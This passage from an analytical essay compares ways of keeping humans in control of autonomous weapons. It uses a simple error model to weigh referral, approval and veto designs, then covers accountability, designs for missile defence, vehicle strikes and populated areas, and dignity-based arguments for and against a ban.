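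The same weights can be used to compare holding fire with letting the software decide as the default for the 50 failed referrals. If the software is wrong equally often about threats and harmless objects, holding fire does less harm when fewer than about 56% of the 50 are real threats, and letting the software decide does less harm above that. Always holding fire therefore makes sense for ambiguous vehicles on a civilian road, but much less sense for ambiguous objects in a missile raid.

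Referral also loses its advantage if operators are no better than the software on hard contacts. Referral gives 29 errors if both are wrong on 20% of these contacts, and 39 if operators are wrong on 30%.

The software must also recognise which contacts are hard. If it misclassifies half of them as clear, it refers only 50 contacts and total errors rise to 24. Division by target type, with 23 errors, is then slightly better, because a rule such as "refer every small boat" doesn't rely on the software's confidence. However, the software still has to identify boats correctly, and the model's assumption that 60 of the 100 contacts in the chosen category are hard favours this design.

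Adding operators would improve approval more than the other methods. If operators could review all 1,000 contacts properly, approval would result in 19 errors, the same as referral but with ten times the work. Operators would make fewer errors if they were better than the software at judging clear contacts. But if boredom raised their error rate on those contacts to 3%, the total would be 37 errors, more than the machine would make alone.

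The model puts approval at a disadvantage by making operators check every contact, including those the software would leave alone. A real policy may require approval only for attacks. If the software recommended attacking 100 of the 1,000 contacts, operators could review all 100 properly, including those about which the software was wrongly confident. This is an advantage over referring only uncertain cases, which would let the confident attacks go ahead. Requiring approval only for attacks would not catch missed threats, because the software never recommends attacking them. A veto has the same weakness, because it only lets operators stop attacks.

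### Whom investigators can hold to account

If an operator must approve every attack, investigators can name the person who made each decision, though this establishes little if that person had only nine seconds to decide. When the operator has only a veto, the clearest human decision is usually the commander's order to switch the weapon on. An operator is harder to blame for failing to stop an attack than for approving it, because silence does not necessarily mean the operator agreed.

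When software refers uncertain cases to operators, errors trace back to two groups of people. In the model, the ten errors on hard contacts trace back to operators, and the nine on clear contacts to the people who developed the software and set its confidence threshold. An army that investigates only its operators would miss almost half the errors. Dividing decisions by target type is easier to explain to outsiders, because they can read in advance that people decide about boats and software decides about missiles. But if the software mistakes a boat for a missile, the case never reaches the operator who should have decided it.

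Full advance authorisation also identifies one person to hold responsible, the commander, but the commander may have known very little about the object the weapon hit. Under a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, discussed by Amoroso and Tamburrini, a commander controls an outcome if an order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without that order. In a crowded and changing place, a commander can seldom be confident that the situation is similar enough to the one planned for, and could later use that uncertainty as a defence. According to Just Security, it is also unclear whether command responsibility would reach the commander who approved the attack on the tank formation if the drones later broke the law while hunting for the scattered tanks.

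According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a conscientious commander would use such weapons only where the conditions that make killing permissible are known to hold, and would be responsible for using them anywhere else. This works for an empty stretch of sea but is less convincing for the valley with the bulldozer, where the commander would have to know what every large vehicle was doing.

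Conn and colleagues suggest that developers keep a database for each weapon system, whatever its design, to make responsibility easier to trace. It would list every autonomous function, its known risks and the people responsible for it at each stage, from research to use in the field. The idea comes partly from aviation, where crash investigators examine the aircraft's whole history. Most such databases would probably be secret, so they would help an army's own investigators more than a victim's family.

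### Designs for different settings

In *missile defence*, a veto within pre-set rules usually fits best. Operators may have no time to approve each shot, few civilian objects behave like missiles, and missiles carry no people. The main difficulty is avoiding friendly aircraft, as the Patriot shootdowns showed. A defender can therefore combine the veto with division by target type, so that the weapon fires at ballistic missiles unless stopped but needs approval for anything that could be a crewed aircraft. This would slow the response to some cruise missiles, which can look like aircraft on radar. Full advance authorisation would gain little over a veto that operators have no time to use, and they could no longer switch off a system that keeps making the same mistake.

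*Strikes on vehicles* differ by whether someone has already chosen the vehicle. If planners have chosen a particular tank, an operator can approve the attack after checking that the tank is still there and that no civilians have arrived. If a drone is searching for tanks, having it refer uncertain cases to an operator is efficient in open country where civilian traffic is rare and the link works. This is a poor choice near farms or building sites, where the classifier may mistake a tractor or bulldozer for a tank with high confidence. It is safer there for an operator to approve every attack, and with most vehicles there is enough time to do so.

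Whether a vehicle is occupied matters too. The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack tanks, within limits, because a tank is military by nature. Amoroso and Tamburrini group occupied vehicles with people, so they would require an operator to at least approve the attack, even in an empty desert. This takes more time but gives the operator a chance to notice if the crew is climbing out to surrender.

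For *attacks on people*, no public evidence supports any of the designs that let software attack by itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require human approval even in a zone without civilians, so that a person can check whether the target is wounded or surrendering. They apply this to the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun on the border with North Korea that can reportedly run in a fully autonomous mode.

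Operator approval is not always enough either, because its value depends on what the software is used to find. Conn and colleagues separate three uses of face, posture or behaviour recognition. Software could confirm that someone is a particular person, search for that person in a public place, or select everyone who shares some characteristic, such as wearing glasses. When the software identifies a particular person, an operator can check the identification against other intelligence. When it selects people by a shared characteristic, the operator can confirm that someone has the characteristic and still have no reason to think that person is a lawful target.

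*Populated areas* need more human control whatever the target. They have more hard contacts, which strains the operators. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 contacts are hard instead of 100. The machine alone would make 67 errors. Referral would result in 55, because the operators could still properly review only 120 contacts. With enough operators for all 300, the total would fall to 37. A commander who can't get that many operators could cut the number of attacks to match the number of reviews the available operators can do. Letting the software decide the surplus would keep up the pace, but its mistakes are most likely to kill civilians in these areas.

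### Limits whatever the error rate

The comparison so far covers only errors, time and evidence, but some people think certain uses would be wrong even if the machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier. The ICRC (2026) renewed its call for binding rules after the November conference, and A News reports that the ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans.

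The main moral argument against letting machines choose whom to kill concerns dignity. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite Sparrow's view that even in war we must acknowledge the people we fight as persons. When a machine chooses, no human has decided whether that particular person should live or die, which Sparrow finds profoundly disrespectful. The victim also cannot appeal to the humanity of someone on the other side. A soldier who may legally shoot an enemy can still choose to show mercy, but a weapon that has matched its target profile cannot. A lower error rate would not answer this objection, because the objection applies as much to killing lawful targets as to killing people by mistake.

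Burri replies that a machine is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this reduces a decision about life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. The comparison is also weak because nobody builds and releases a lion to kill particular kinds of people. A stronger reply is that much ordinary warfare fails the same test. A gunner who shells a trench from 20 kilometres away doesn't decide about each soldier in it, and those soldiers can't appeal to the gunner. Supporters of a ban could answer that the gunner has at least chosen that trench at that moment. This distinguishes shelling from a weapon that searches for people over several hours, but hardly from one released over the same trench for ten seconds.

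The argument also rules out more than targeting people. If it is wrong for a machine to choose a soldier on foot as a target, it is hard to see why it may choose a tank with three soldiers inside. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this implication. The ICRC's distinction between people and military objects needs a different justification, such as the greater risk of misidentifying people.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can also argue that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. If soldiers in some kind of operation mistakenly kill 20 civilians and a machine would kill ten, a ban would mean ten more deaths. Its supporters would then have to explain why the dignity of the people a machine would kill matters more than the ten lives it would save. Arkin hoped for machines that would follow the laws of war better than people do, partly because machines feel no fear or anger, but he did not assume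 they could be built. Nobody has publicly shown that such a machine exists for attacks on people, so a ban today would not give up a known benefit. States could include a review date in the ban in case that changes.

A ban on a whole use would also be easier to enforce than a rule that permits any weapon below a certain error rate. Developers can change a weapon's software after a test, and its error rate may differ from one town to the next. Both rules would be hard to enforce, because outsiders often can't tell whether a person or a machine chose a target. But for the error-rate rule, inspectors would also need access to the test data, the current software and a reliable count of the people the weapon had wrongly killed.
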